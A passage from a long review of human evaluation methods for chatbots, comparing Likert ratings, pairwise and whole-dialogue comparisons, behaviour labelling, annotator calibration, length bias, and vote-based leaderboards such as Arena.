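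One of the six bots was deliberately bad. It picked replies at random from other conversations and replaced some words, which produced sentences such as "I have broken have a job." A worker passed the quality check only if their ratings for this bot were significantly lower than their ratings for the other five. Since the check compares a worker's ratings with one another, strict and lenient workers can both pass, but someone who gives every bot a high score fails.

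The researchers then standardised the scores of the workers who passed:

standardised score = (score − worker's average) / SD of the worker's scores

If one worker gives three bots 20, 50 and 80, and another gives them 80, 85 and 90, both sets become −1, 0 and 1. This removes differences in leniency and in how much of the scale people use. The calibration by Kulikov and colleagues corrects only for leniency.

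Ji and colleagues ran the experiment twice on the same ten bots, with about 250 workers each time. The bots' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969. For individual statements, the correlation ranged from 0.65 for seeming robotic to 0.96 for fluency, with 0.94 for repetition. Each run cost less than $250. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that annotators are too biased and noisy for ratings to work.

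Standardising the scores added little to this success, because the raw scores already had a correlation of 0.959. Each bot had between 73 and 114 usable conversations in each run, and workers were assigned at random, so most of the differences in leniency averaged out. Standardising matters more when there are few judges or when different judges rate different systems. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of companion chatbots, used three language models as judges, and the most lenient scored almost a point higher than the strictest on English conversations. One chatbot ranked first on plain averages but third after a correction for the judges' severity. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), raw and standardised scores also ranked translation systems differently.

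The correlation of 0.969 also overstates how reliably the method ranks bots of similar quality. The ten bots' scores ranged from about 29 to 52 points out of 100, and an order is easy to reproduce when scores are spread that widely. Among similar bots, the order was unstable. In the second run, the second and third bots swapped places, the sixth moved up to fourth, and the bottom three finished in reverse order. When the researchers tested every pair of bots for a significant difference at the 5% level, the two runs led to the same conclusion for 82% of pairs.

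In the first run, 69.5% of workers passed the quality check, and in the second only 56.0% did. At those rates, a team has to collect about 142 or 177 conversations to get 100 usable ones. Low pay may be part of the reason, since workers received $0.99 for six conversations of nearly seven minutes each, or about $1.50 an hour.

Passing the check proves only that a worker can distinguish a normal chatbot from one that talks nonsense, not that they can distinguish two good ones. One weakness of standardising is that it gives a worker who barely distinguished between the bots as much influence as one who found a bot unbearable. It also measures each bot against the others that the worker happened to meet. Each worker saw only five of the ten bots, so an average bot would be marked down if the other four were good. Random assignment evens this out over many workers, but a small experiment might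 not have enough of them.

Some corrections also allow for uneven steps between the points of a scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a *many-facet Rasch model*, which estimates how strict each rater is, how hard each question is to agree with, and how hard it is to move from one answer to the next. The steps can differ in size but are the same for every rater, which is a problem if raters use the scale in very different ways. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where experts scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, one annotator gave extreme scores (1 or 5) 10% of the time and another 81%.

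### Whether choosing is easier than scoring

If annotators use scales so differently, asking which of two things they prefer seems simpler, and *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* found some advantage in doing so. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 when they chose between pairs, and from 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores. Individual habits persisted, though, as some annotators never declared a tie and others did so in up to a quarter of their judgments.

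The advantage of pairwise comparison depends on the question annotators are asked. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired scriptwriters to write dialogues and had language models suggest the next line at each turn. In pilot studies, they asked annotators which of two lines was the more reasonable way to continue, but the annotators struggled to rank one reasonable line above another consistently. The researchers concluded that people see reasonableness as something a reply either has or lacks, so a forced choice between two reasonable replies adds noise. They switched to a yes/no question about whether a single line was reasonable.

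The yes/no question had a different drawback, which was that nearly all the models scored about the same for reasonableness, though questions about content and style did distinguish them. Subasic and colleagues find the similar scores unsurprising because language models mostly write reasonable replies. They do not report figures from the pilot, so it is unclear how much worse the choices were. Choosing between chats may also be a problem only for qualities with a clear threshold. If two chats are both reasonable but one is much more enjoyable, an annotator might have no trouble choosing the more enjoyable one.

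Choosing between replies and scoring them can also lead to different verdicts. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators score replies to instructions from 1 to 7, and separately collected choices between pairs of the same replies, with "equal" as an option. When they converted the scores into preferences, the two methods agreed on only 40.6% of the 500 pairs compared.

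Most mismatches were mild. One method gave a tie and the other a winner in 45% of pairs, while the two methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2%. When both picked a winner, they agreed about two thirds of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between people, because a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when one side said "equal". Mismatches were also more common when the two replies were close in quality.

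Annotators' explanations suggest that they also attend to different things when choosing between replies than when scoring them. In one case, those who chose between two replies preferred the one with more content and found the other dull, while those who scored replies one at a time penalised the preferred reply for being dense and ignoring part of the instructions. Bansal and colleagues found that this difference could affect a comparison between systems. They built two versions of a chatbot, one trained to select replies using ratings and the other using choices. When people judged by choosing, the choice-based version beat a reference model 45.1% of the time and the ratings-based version 39.2%. When people judged by scoring, the two versions were about equal.

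Annotators also disagree when they choose between replies, because the choice still depends on each annotator's taste. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons between replies from six language models, in which two screened experts judged every pair. The two experts gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, in a task that allowed ties.

### A bias that all annotators share

Calibration, standardising and forced choices all deal with differences between annotators, so they can't correct a mistake that every annotator makes. Suppose bot A's confident tone leads every annotator to score it 0.3 points too high. Calibration will leave those 0.3 points in the estimate of A's quality, because the annotators don't differ on them. The tone will also sway people towards A when they choose between it and another bot. Recruiting more annotators makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove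 the bias.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found a bias of this kind in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They used hidden instructions to make language models write more or less assertively, and in simpler or more complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the replies from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated their assertiveness and complexity. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

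Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more of them when the reply was assertive. They also wrongly judged assertive or complex replies to be less repetitive. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), but this alone doesn't prove a bias, since good replies may also sound more confident. The researchers knew what they were testing when they marked the errors, so their judgments are not a perfect standard.

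Hosking and colleagues studied single replies to requests such as summarising an article, so the size of the effect in a long chat is unknown. But repetition is the fault Li, Weston and Roller most wanted human judges to catch. If a confident style makes a bot seem less repetitive than it is, annotators may overlook the repetition even when they read the whole conversation, whichever scale they use.

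## Experiments that run several protocols on the same chatbots

When ratings fail to separate two bots, the protocol may be too weak, or the bots may be equally good. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to judge the same bots in several ways. Three studies did so between 2019 and 2023, with conflicting results. In the 2019 study, comparisons of whole dialogues mostly did better than ratings. In the 2022 study, the best protocol depended on the bots, and in the 2023 study, ratings did better than comparisons.

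### How ACUTE-Eval works

In ACUTE-Eval, the whole-dialogue comparison that Li, Weston and Roller proposed, an annotator reads two saved conversations, each between a bot and a person. The bots' messages are coloured and the people's are grey, so that the annotator focuses on the bots. The annotator then answers one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", and must choose one of the two bots.

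Each worker's first pair was a control that paired a conversation between two people with one involving a weak bot. The researchers discarded the votes of workers who preferred the bot or never gave a reason for their choices. They also limited each worker to a few pairs, because their early results had been hard to replicate when a few people cast many of the votes. As a further check, they compared a bot with itself, and the votes split close to 50–50.

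To choose the wording of the questions, they had about 20 annotators answer each of 13 candidate questions about a single handpicked pair of conversations, one with a person and one with a repetitive bot. For interestingness, the share who chose the majority answer ranged from 69.6%, when annotators were asked which speaker was more boring, to 86.7%, when they had to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring. With so few votes, a 17-point difference can easily be due to chance. A wording that works for comparing a person with a poor bot may also not be the best one for comparing two similar bots.

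### Counting significant differences

The researchers tested seven bots and human speakers on PersonaChat, and four bots and humans on Wizard of Wikipedia, a task in which one speaker can look up facts about the topic. Most of the conversations came from earlier papers, as did the Likert scores. The table includes only pairs for which an earlier paper had rated both members, and counts how many differed significantly at the 5% level.

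| Task and question | Pairs | Likert ratings | ACUTE-Eval, chats with people | ACUTE-Eval, self-chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, engagingness | 10 | 6 | 8 | – |
| PersonaChat, interestingness | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
| PersonaChat, humanness | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
| PersonaChat, engagingness | 9 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

The first three rows support the criticism of ratings, though in two of them the difference is only one pair. In the last row, ratings separated more pairs than ACUTE-Eval on chats with people, and ACUTE-Eval separated more only on self-chats. The ratings also came from different workers, who were recruited at other times and asked a different question, and the number of judgments was not matched. So the table can't show how many differences each method would find for the same effort.

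Li, Weston and Roller compared the effort that different evaluation methods required for one closely matched pair of PersonaChat bots. They drew judgments at random from their data and calculated how often a given number of working hours would produce a significant result. Both forms of ACUTE-Eval reached significance, but the ratings did not. The test is fair but covers only one pair of bots and one question.

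The count for Wizard of Wikipedia also doesn't show a large disagreement about one of the four bots, which picked its replies from a stored collection without looking anything up. People who chatted with this bot rated it 1.2 points below human speakers for engagingness, a gap twice as large as any between two bots. In ACUTE-Eval, however, readers preferred it to the humans 52% of the time. The bot and the humans are almost certainly one of the two pairs that ACUTE-Eval failed to separate, and here the ratings seem closer to the truth. When asked about knowledge, readers again judged the bot about equal to the humans.

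### When bots talk to themselves

Running ACUTE-Eval on human-bot chats saves money only if the conversations already exist. Roller and colleagues point out that a team starting from nothing must pay for both the conversations and the comparisons, although it can use each conversation in several pairs. Twenty conversations for each of two bots make 400 possible pairs, but 400 votes on those pairs still cover only 20 conversations per bot. If several of those conversations happened to be about a dull topic, collecting more votes would not correct for it.

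Self-chat avoids most of that cost. Annotators ranked six of the seven PersonaChat bots in the same order on self-chats as on chats with people. The exception was the Hugging Face bot from ConvAI2. On chats with people, it came fourth, and annotators preferred it to the contest's simple baseline 55% of the time. When it talked to itself, its conversations quickly degenerated, and it lost to every other bot and beat the baseline in only 26% of comparisons.

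Self-chat was probably more sensitive for the same reason it went wrong here. A self-chat contains twice as much of the bot's writing, and no person can change the subject when the bot gets stuck. Faults therefore grow, including some that a human partner would never see. When sensitivity is measured by counting significant differences, the baseline's lopsided win over the Hugging Face bot counts in self-chat's favor, even though people who read the bots' chats with humans slightly preferred the Hugging Face bot. Li, Weston and Roller recommend self-chat for early experiments but advise caution about the results.

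### Five protocols and three pairs of bots

Smith and colleagues, a group that included Weston and Roller, gave the rival protocols a more equal test. They used four versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot built by Facebook's researchers. The standard version has 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and has to write at least 20 tokens per reply. They paired it with three others, each of which differed from it in one respect:

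- the same network without the minimum length
- a much smaller network with 90 million parameters
- a network of the same size that had learned only from Reddit posts and lacked the final training on conversations, known as fine-tuning

Crowdworkers held six-turn chats that began with a fixed "Hi!". In some chats, they compared replies at each turn. In others, they talked to one bot, marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and gave a final score from 1 to 5. Other workers used the ACUTE-Eval method to compare finished chats or self-chats.

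The researchers expected the standard version to be the best of the four, so they took a higher win rate for it as a sign that a protocol was more sensitive. For the two single-bot methods, they calculated the win rate by drawing pairs of scores at random and counting how often the standard version scored higher.

| Difference and question | Per-turn comparison | Whole dialogues, chats with people | Whole dialogues, self-chats | Marks on each reply | Final rating |
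|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length: preference | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Length: humanness | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| Length: interestingness | 84% | 85% | 73% | 60% | 65% |
| Size: preference | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Size: humanness | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| Size: interestingness | 55% | 59% | 57% | 55% | 64% |
| Fine-tuning: preference | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
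| Fine-tuning: humanness | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning: interestingness | 85% | 59% | 64% | 60% | 70% |

The best protocol depends on how the chatbots differ. Both kinds of pairwise comparison show the effect of length most clearly, while final ratings are best at showing the effect of size and per-turn comparison is best at showing the effect of fine-tuning. Smith and colleagues also estimated how much working time each protocol needed to produce a significant result, and found roughly the same pattern.

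The columns use slightly different scales. The 93% in the first column is the share of conversations in which the standard version won more of turns 2 to 6, a measure the researchers chose because it separated the bots best. The figure for humanness is 81% when counted reply by reply over all six turns, still far above the 54% from whole-dialogue comparison. Smith and colleagues attribute this difference to who was judging. The Reddit-trained bot often wrote things that made little sense in context, which is obvious to someone waiting for an answer but easier to miss when reading somebody else's chat.

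These two bots' final humanness ratings averaged 4.49 and 3.50. With about 68 ratings per bot, a one-point gap is more than four times its standard error, even at the largest reported standard deviation. Whole-dialogue comparisons had 324 votes on average, and with that many votes, 54% is not significantly different from 50%. A short experiment with a Likert scale therefore showed a large difference that several hundred comparisons did not, which is the reverse of what the 2019 criticism predicts.

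Ratings again took less annotator time than comparisons. Rating one bot on all three questions took 4.39 hours, so the four bots together needed about 18 hours. Comparing one pair of bots on one question took 5.73 hours with per-turn comparisons and 6.03 hours with whole-dialogue comparisons, so covering three pairs and three questions took over 50 hours by either method.

### What changed during a conversation

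The next table gives the standard version's win rate for preference at each turn of the per-turn comparisons.

| Compared with | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 40% | 56% | 67% | 67% | 74% | 72% |
| Smaller network | 26% | 56% | 51% | 54% | 38% | 62% |
| No fine-tuning | 70% | 78% | 74% | 89% | 81% | 89% |

Each figure rests on only a few dozen votes, so most of the variation means little, but the 26% is too low to be chance. The small network usually began by greeting the user, and the standard version often did not. A researcher who compared only opening replies would have concluded that the small network was much better, although the two were about level over the next five turns. They would also have picked the wrong winner in the first row. These results support the criticism of single-turn comparison more directly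 than an argument about repetition does, although the problem here was caused by a greeting and could perhaps be fixed just by using later turns.

In the single-bot chats, workers' marks for later replies tended to predict their final ratings better than marks for earlier ones. Smith and colleagues read this as a possible recency bias. A less worrying explanation is that the first turn or two are mostly pleasantries, so marks for them may be less informative about the bot.

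Smith and colleagues also report that both kinds of single-bot score depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different workers were online, so they ran all four bots at the same time. A team that rated its old bot in March and its new one in May could mistake a change of workers for an improvement in the bot. This is the main practical problem behind the 2019 complaint that ratings from different papers can't be compared.

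They measured the instability by cutting each set of judgments into blocks of 45 working minutes and calculating the win rate in each block. The win rate's standard deviation across blocks was 14 to 16 percentage points for final ratings and 6 to 9 for whole-dialogue comparisons of self-chats. Much of this gap arises because annotators can make about 40 comparisons in 45 minutes but complete only about a dozen rated chats. Chance alone would make the win rate from 40 votes vary by about 8 points, so the comparisons show no sign of drift on this measure. With so few chats per block, the ratings would look unstable even if the workers never changed.

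### Four bots and 400 long conversations

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi tested the protocols on longer chats. 46 students held 400 conversations, averaging 30 messages each, with four chatbots. Professional annotators read the conversations and judged eight qualities, including consistency, relevance and overall quality. They rated each whole dialogue and each reply from 1 to 5, and they compared pairs of dialogues, where they could answer "neither" if they saw no difference.

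Four bots form six pairs, so comparing each pair on eight qualities gives 48 chances to find a difference. To make the count fair, the researchers cut the ratings down to 32 dialogues per bot to match the 32 comparisons they had for each pair.

| Method | Significant differences per quality, of 6 | Total, of 48 | Overall quality, of 6 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two dialogues | 0–2 | 6 | 1 | 4.4 minutes per pair |
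| Rating a dialogue | 1–3 | 18 | 1 | 2.8 minutes |
| Rating every reply | 1–5 | 26 | 4 | 19.9 minutes per dialogue |

The comparisons gave six significant differences in 48 tests, which is a poor result because about two would be expected by chance at the 5% level. Ratings of whole dialogues gave three times as many. But on overall quality, which is closest to what Li, Weston and Roller asked, comparing and rating gave one difference each.

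The matching favored the comparisons by giving them more annotation time. One set of 32 ratings for a bot serves in all three of its pairings, while each pairing needs its own comparisons. In this test, the 128 ratings take about 6 hours and the 192 comparisons about 14. With only two bots, the ratings would take longer, because 64 ratings take 3 hours and 32 comparisons take about 2.3.

### Labelling what the bot did

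The researchers were mainly interested in their own method, ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation). An annotator goes through a conversation and marks whether each of the bot's replies shows a particular behaviour. There are 16 behaviours, such as contradicting an earlier statement, repeating information inappropriately, ignoring what the user said, or showing empathy. A bot's score for a behaviour is the share of its replies that show it, so nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for a contradiction.

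In the first pilot, annotators had to keep up to nine labels in mind and hardly agreed on which ones applied (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers then split the work into small tasks of one to four labels, and agreement among graduate-level annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.50. They also wrote three training conversations for each task, showed annotators their mistakes after each one, and admitted only those who did well on the third.

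In the main study, annotators agreed more on most of these labels than on ratings or comparisons. Self-contradiction labels also differed significantly in five of the six pairs of bots and repetition labels in three, whereas consistency ratings differed in two pairs and consistency comparisons in one. Li, Weston and Roller had worried about both faults, and annotators detected them best by checking each reply separately.

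Some of that sensitivity may be an artefact of the statistical test. The researchers tested differences in the share of replies, and 32 dialogues contain about 480 replies. If they treated replies from the same dialogue as independent, they overstated the evidence.

The labels show how often the bots make particular mistakes, which an average score cannot. Between 15% and 20% of replies violated common sense, about 10% ignored the user, and about 5% contained a contradiction or repetition. If contradictions and repetitions were spread evenly, more than half of the conversations would include at least one. Developers can act on these figures, but labelling a dialogue takes 15.2 minutes even with the shorter list of behaviours that the researchers finally recommended, over five times as long as rating it. The researchers think rating whole dialogues may be the most cost-effective way to measure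 overall quality alone.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from sample size. With 32 forced choices, one bot has to win at least 23, or 72%, for a significant result. In the 28 PersonaChat comparisons that Li, Weston and Roller ran on chats with people, the highest win rate for engagingness was 71%. With the same win rates but only 32 votes per pair, none of their differences would have been significant. Small samples are less of a problem for ratings. With 32 ratings per bot, a gap of half a standard deviation is enough for significance, and if annotators have no bias, that gap corresponds to a win rate of about 64%.

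The comparisons also lose the "neither" votes, because the test the researchers used ignores ties. ACUTE-Eval forces a choice, so every vote counts, including those from people who saw no difference.

The annotators differed as well. Comparisons have an advantage over ratings when some annotators are much stricter than others, and a company's selected annotators may vary less than a crowd recruited online. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) tested the effect of the annotators directly, using four groups. The students who had held the 400 dialogues and 32 of the company's annotators each rated the full set as a group, while eight other students rated 228 dialogues and three chatbot developers rated 177. All four groups also compared pairs of dialogues. The gaps between bots changed less from group to group in the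 ratings than in the comparisons, which is unexpected if ratings depend so much on who gives them.

The groups agreed little on single dialogues with either method, but personal differences averaged out over many dialogues. The developers saw larger gaps between the bots than everyone else did, so a team that relies on its own staff may find significant differences that ordinary users would barely notice. Finch and colleagues had only three developers and eight outside students, too few to say much about either group in general.

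Chat length may matter too. A reader comparing two chats in this study had to keep about 60 messages in mind, compared with roughly 24 in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. People probably lose track and choose almost at random, especially when they have to decide on eight qualities at once, but none of the three studies varied the length to test this.

Finally, the best protocol depends on how the bots differ. When Smith and colleagues varied only that, the protocol that did best changed. Reading conversations side by side quickly shows that one bot writes longer replies throughout, while the person talking to a bot is the first to notice when it fails to make sense. The 2019 result came from one collection of bots, so it was unlikely to hold for all bots.

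### Later comparisons of scoring and choosing

Smith and colleagues had assumed in advance which bot was better. *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (2023), by Liu, Lange and colleagues, avoided that assumption in a test of four bots from Amazon's researchers. At each turn of a live chat, some workers had to choose the better of two replies, while others could approve of both, one or neither. A third group saw one reply at a time and marked it as appropriate or not.

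Marking single replies gave the least trustworthy result. Workers approved of 94% of the replies from a bot with 345 million parameters and 87% of those from a larger version with 1.5 billion, although the larger bot had won 61% of the forced choices between them. The researchers suspect that some workers approved of everything, which is the kind of annotator bias the 2019 critics had in mind. There were only 12 or 13 conversations per bot, so two or three such workers could have reversed the order.

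Liu, Lange and colleagues calculate that forced choice needs 196 turns and free approval 667, and conclude that forced choice is more sensitive. Most of that difference seems to come from how they define the gap between the bots. The 196 turns can detect a 60% win rate, which is a 20-point gap (60% to 40%), while the 667 turns can detect a 10-point gap in approval. Detecting a 10-point gap by forced choice (55% to 45%) would take about 780 turns.

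Forced choice may also exaggerate the differences between bots. One pair had a gap of 24 points when workers had to choose one reply, but only 6 when they could approve of both, and the smaller gap was not significant. Workers also selected the reply shown first 55% of the time and the reply shown second 49% of the time. Randomizing the order keeps this bias from favouring either bot, but votes influenced by the order still add noise.

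*PersEvalBench* (2026) shows one way in which a short scale loses information. It used 403 pairs of replies in which only one reply made appropriate use of what the user had said before. When five language models compared the two replies directly, they identified the better one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each reply from 1 to 5, the better one got the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs. The two replies tied in 35.9% of pairs, and the worse one scored higher in about 1%. Breaking the ties at random would raise the accuracy of scoring to about 81%, which suggests that the scale had too few steps for the judges to express small differences. People might behave differently, but this loss is not due to bias, and calibration would not repair it.

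The two formats often agree. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which tested language models for health chatbots in Indian languages, a Llama model came last in both ratings and comparisons. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) reports very similar results from scales and comparisons for the gestures of animated speakers. When the differences between systems are large, researchers can probably use whichever format is more convenient.

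### More sensitive or more biased?

All these studies count a protocol as better if it separates bots. The two BlenderBot versions that differ only in minimum reply length show why this is risky. Annotators who compared whole dialogues preferred the version with longer replies 77% of the time. In the simple model used earlier for sample sizes, such a win rate implies a gap of about 0.7 points in the ratings, even if annotator bias accounts for half of the variance in ratings. The actual gap was 0.17 points, with an uncertainty of about the same size. Noise alone does not explain this discrepancy, so people who compared the bots were influenced by something that hardly affected people who rated them.

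Longer replies may give the user more to respond to, and a side-by-side view may simply reveal that benefit. Workers who chose them often mentioned information and detail. But readers may also use length as a shortcut, because it is the easiest difference to see between two texts side by side. The marks on single replies suggest that both explanations are partly right. People in a live chat found 44% of the replies from the bot with longer replies interesting, compared with 35% of the other bot's, so the benefit is probably real. Yet they marked almost the same share of each bot's replies as good for preference (70% and 71%), which makes the 77% look inflated.

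A researcher can separate the two explanations by changing the length while keeping the intended quality the same. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to this with legal documents in *JudgmentBench*. They instructed a language model to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks, and 51 lawyers either compared the answers or scored them with detailed lists of criteria. The lawyers recovered the intended order in 66.9% of comparisons, but in only 54.2% when they used the lists. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for scoring with a list.

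Comparisons clearly did better than the lists of criteria, but the better answers were also usually longer. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote the weaker answers to reverse the difference in length, and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share from the main result would leave a success rate of about 56%, hardly better than the lists. They warn against calling all of this bias, since a careful legal answer may need more words. Their lists are also much more elaborate than a Likert scale, and the experiment did not involve conversations.

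Doctors seem to be influenced in a similar way. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices by clinicians between answers to medical questions and found that the preferred answers tended to be longer. For the 5,168 choices where the same clinician had also rated both answers, length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choice slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

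They class completeness as a surface feature, but an answer that leaves out a warning sign is a worse answer. In 46.0% of choices, the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other, though many of these may be pairs of equally safe answers. Clinicians chose the answer they themselves rated as more harmful in only 4.0% of choices. Preferences therefore often reveal little about safety, but less often favor the more harmful answer.

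*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people also gave longer responses higher ratings when judging them individually, whether they read or heard them. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which covered several languages, found only a slight preference for longer answers in comparisons, and that preference weakened once the difference exceeded 100 words. Side-by-side viewing may strengthen the preference for length, as it seems to have done with BlenderBot, but switching to a rating scale will not remove it.

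Researchers can check a measure's validity by testing whether it predicts something that matters outside the protocol. The ABC-Eval experiment did this with the overall ratings given by the students who had held the chats. Comparisons by outside readers predicted these ratings worst, and behaviour labels generally predicted them best. Even among the labels, sensitivity to differences between bots was a poor guide to how well a label predicted the ratings. Getting facts wrong was the only behaviour that differed significantly in all six pairs of bots, but the labels about knowledge were weak predictors of how much the students had liked a chat. Violations of common sense were among the best predictors, though they distinguished only two pairs.

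## Ratings and votes from chatbots in public use

Most of the experiments so far relied on tens or hundreds of judgments per bot. A chatbot in public use can attract thousands of ratings or millions of votes, at almost no cost per judgment. This many judgments would average out random noise, but the two standard protocols have other problems too.

### Ratings of an Alexa Prize bot

In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, Liang, Zou and Yu studied ratings of Gunrock, the bot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize. Amazon customers talked to it aloud and then rated from one to five how likely they were to talk to it again. The researchers selected 3,608 conversations about films, each ten turns long, so differences in bot, topic or length cannot explain much of the variation in ratings.

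| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 10.7% | 11.2% | 15.7% | 18.4% | 44.0% |

Online reviews of products and hotels also cluster at the top scores. The ratings here have a mean of 3.74 and an SD of 1.39. By the earlier formula, a team needs about 100 such ratings per bot to detect a gap of 0.55 points with 80% power, and about 3,000 to detect a gap of 0.1. Liang, Zou and Yu accept that a statistical test on many noisy ratings can show which of two systems is better.

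Their complaint is that the ratings don't identify the individual conversations that went badly, which a developer needs to find. An expert reviewed 50 randomly chosen conversations that users had rated 5, and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. (The ConvAI2 organisers also scored chats lower than the people who had held them, so part of this difference may come from judging someone else's conversation.)

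Two researchers then compared about 400 pairs of conversations. For each pair, they decided after which conversation they would be more likely to come back if they were the user. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their choices often contradicted the users' ratings, though:

| Gap between the two users' ratings | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
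|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts preferred the lower-rated conversation | 45.0% | 38.3% | 22.0% | 15.7% |

A one-point gap is nearly useless as a guide to the experts' preference, since a coin toss would contradict them half the time. If we treat the experts' choices as correct and assume normal distributions throughout, these rates imply that real differences between the conversations account for at most about a fifth of the variance in ratings. The rest comes from leniency, mood and other differences between users.

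Two experts who agree may still be wrong about what a user enjoyed. The question was whether the user wanted to come back, and the user presumably knows. But some ratings are hard to trust. In one conversation, a user names the Harry Potter films twice without being understood, then names Superman, and the bot asks the user to repeat it. The user says "stop i gotta go" and rates the conversation 5.

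The scale also hides some of users' preferences. Venkatesh and colleagues, who worked on the Alexa Prize at Amazon, found in internal studies that people gave several conversations the same score and yet could clearly rank them. With the distribution above, two randomly chosen conversations get the same rating 28% of the time. This matters less for comparing whole systems, because a slightly better bot will still get 5s from some users who would have given 4s, and the difference will show in an average over thousands of users.

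### Cleaning the ratings

The calibration methods described earlier estimate each annotator's leniency from several scores. Liang, Zou and Yu ignored who had given a rating and looked instead at what had happened in similar conversations. Their method has three stages:

1. They trained BERT, a language model that converts text into lists of numbers, to distinguish real conversations from copies with one message swapped for a random one. The aim was for conversations that flow in similar ways to get similar numbers.
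2. They replaced each rating with the average rating of the 50 most similar conversations, and trained the program to predict which of two conversations had the higher average.
3. They estimated how much each original rating helped or hindered predictions of the experts' choices on 200 pairs. They dropped the harmful ratings and trained the program further on the rest.

On 203 other pairs, the finished program agreed with the experts 89.2% of the time, compared with 73.0% for a program trained on the raw ratings. Leaving out the third stage lowered agreement to 83.7%. The noisy ratings evidently contained much usable information about single conversations.

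However, the experts set the standard for both the cleaning and the test. If a user enjoyed a chat that the experts found dull, the third stage tends to treat that user's rating as an error. The test also excluded pairs where the experts could not tell which was better. So the result shows that a program can predict these experts' taste from users' ratings, but not that it can recover what the users felt.

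### How votes become a ranking

Public voting sites collect choices instead of scores. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any message and gets answers from two anonymous language models. The visitor can then continue the conversation or vote for one model, for a tie or for "both bad". After voting, the visitor learns which models they were. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes for text conversations.

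A plain win rate would depend on which opponents a model happened to meet. The site therefore fits a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each language model a single score *s* and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*s*ᴀ − *s*ʙ) / 400))

A program finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate, and a 400-point lead to odds of 10 to 1. Only the gaps between scores matter, so the site fixes the score of one reference model and measures the others against it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a tie counts as half a win for each side. The site first used Elo, the chess rating system, which gives recent games more weight. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) confirms that the current code fits a Bradley–Terry model and borrows only Elo's scale.

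The model can rank two bots that no one has compared directly. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, the predicted odds of A beating C are 6 to 1.

An advantage of chatbots in public use is the number of votes they can collect. In the November 2026 ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and the second-place model had 1,520. This seven-point lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of 51%. By the earlier formula for choices, detecting it with 80% power would take about 19,000 decisive votes between the two models, though votes against shared opponents also help. Few research teams could pay for that many votes.

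More votes don't help if one score per model is too simple. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that people judge closely related models more decisively than the scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other opponents imply only 60.3%. This is probably because voters comparing similar answers focus on the few details that differ.

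For pairs of versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as predicted, which turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version would beat the old one.

### How long the judged conversations are

Most votes on these sites follow a single exchange. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, 17.76% of prompts were multi-turn, counting only the first vote of each session. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government, the user had sent only one message in 88.7% of 137,113 decisive votes. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports that 5,103 of 7,000 contests were single-turn on Search Arena, which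 compares models that search the web.

The votes are therefore mostly single-turn pairwise comparisons, which Li, Weston and Roller criticised for missing problems that appear only over several turns. Here, however, the person who votes also wrote the message.

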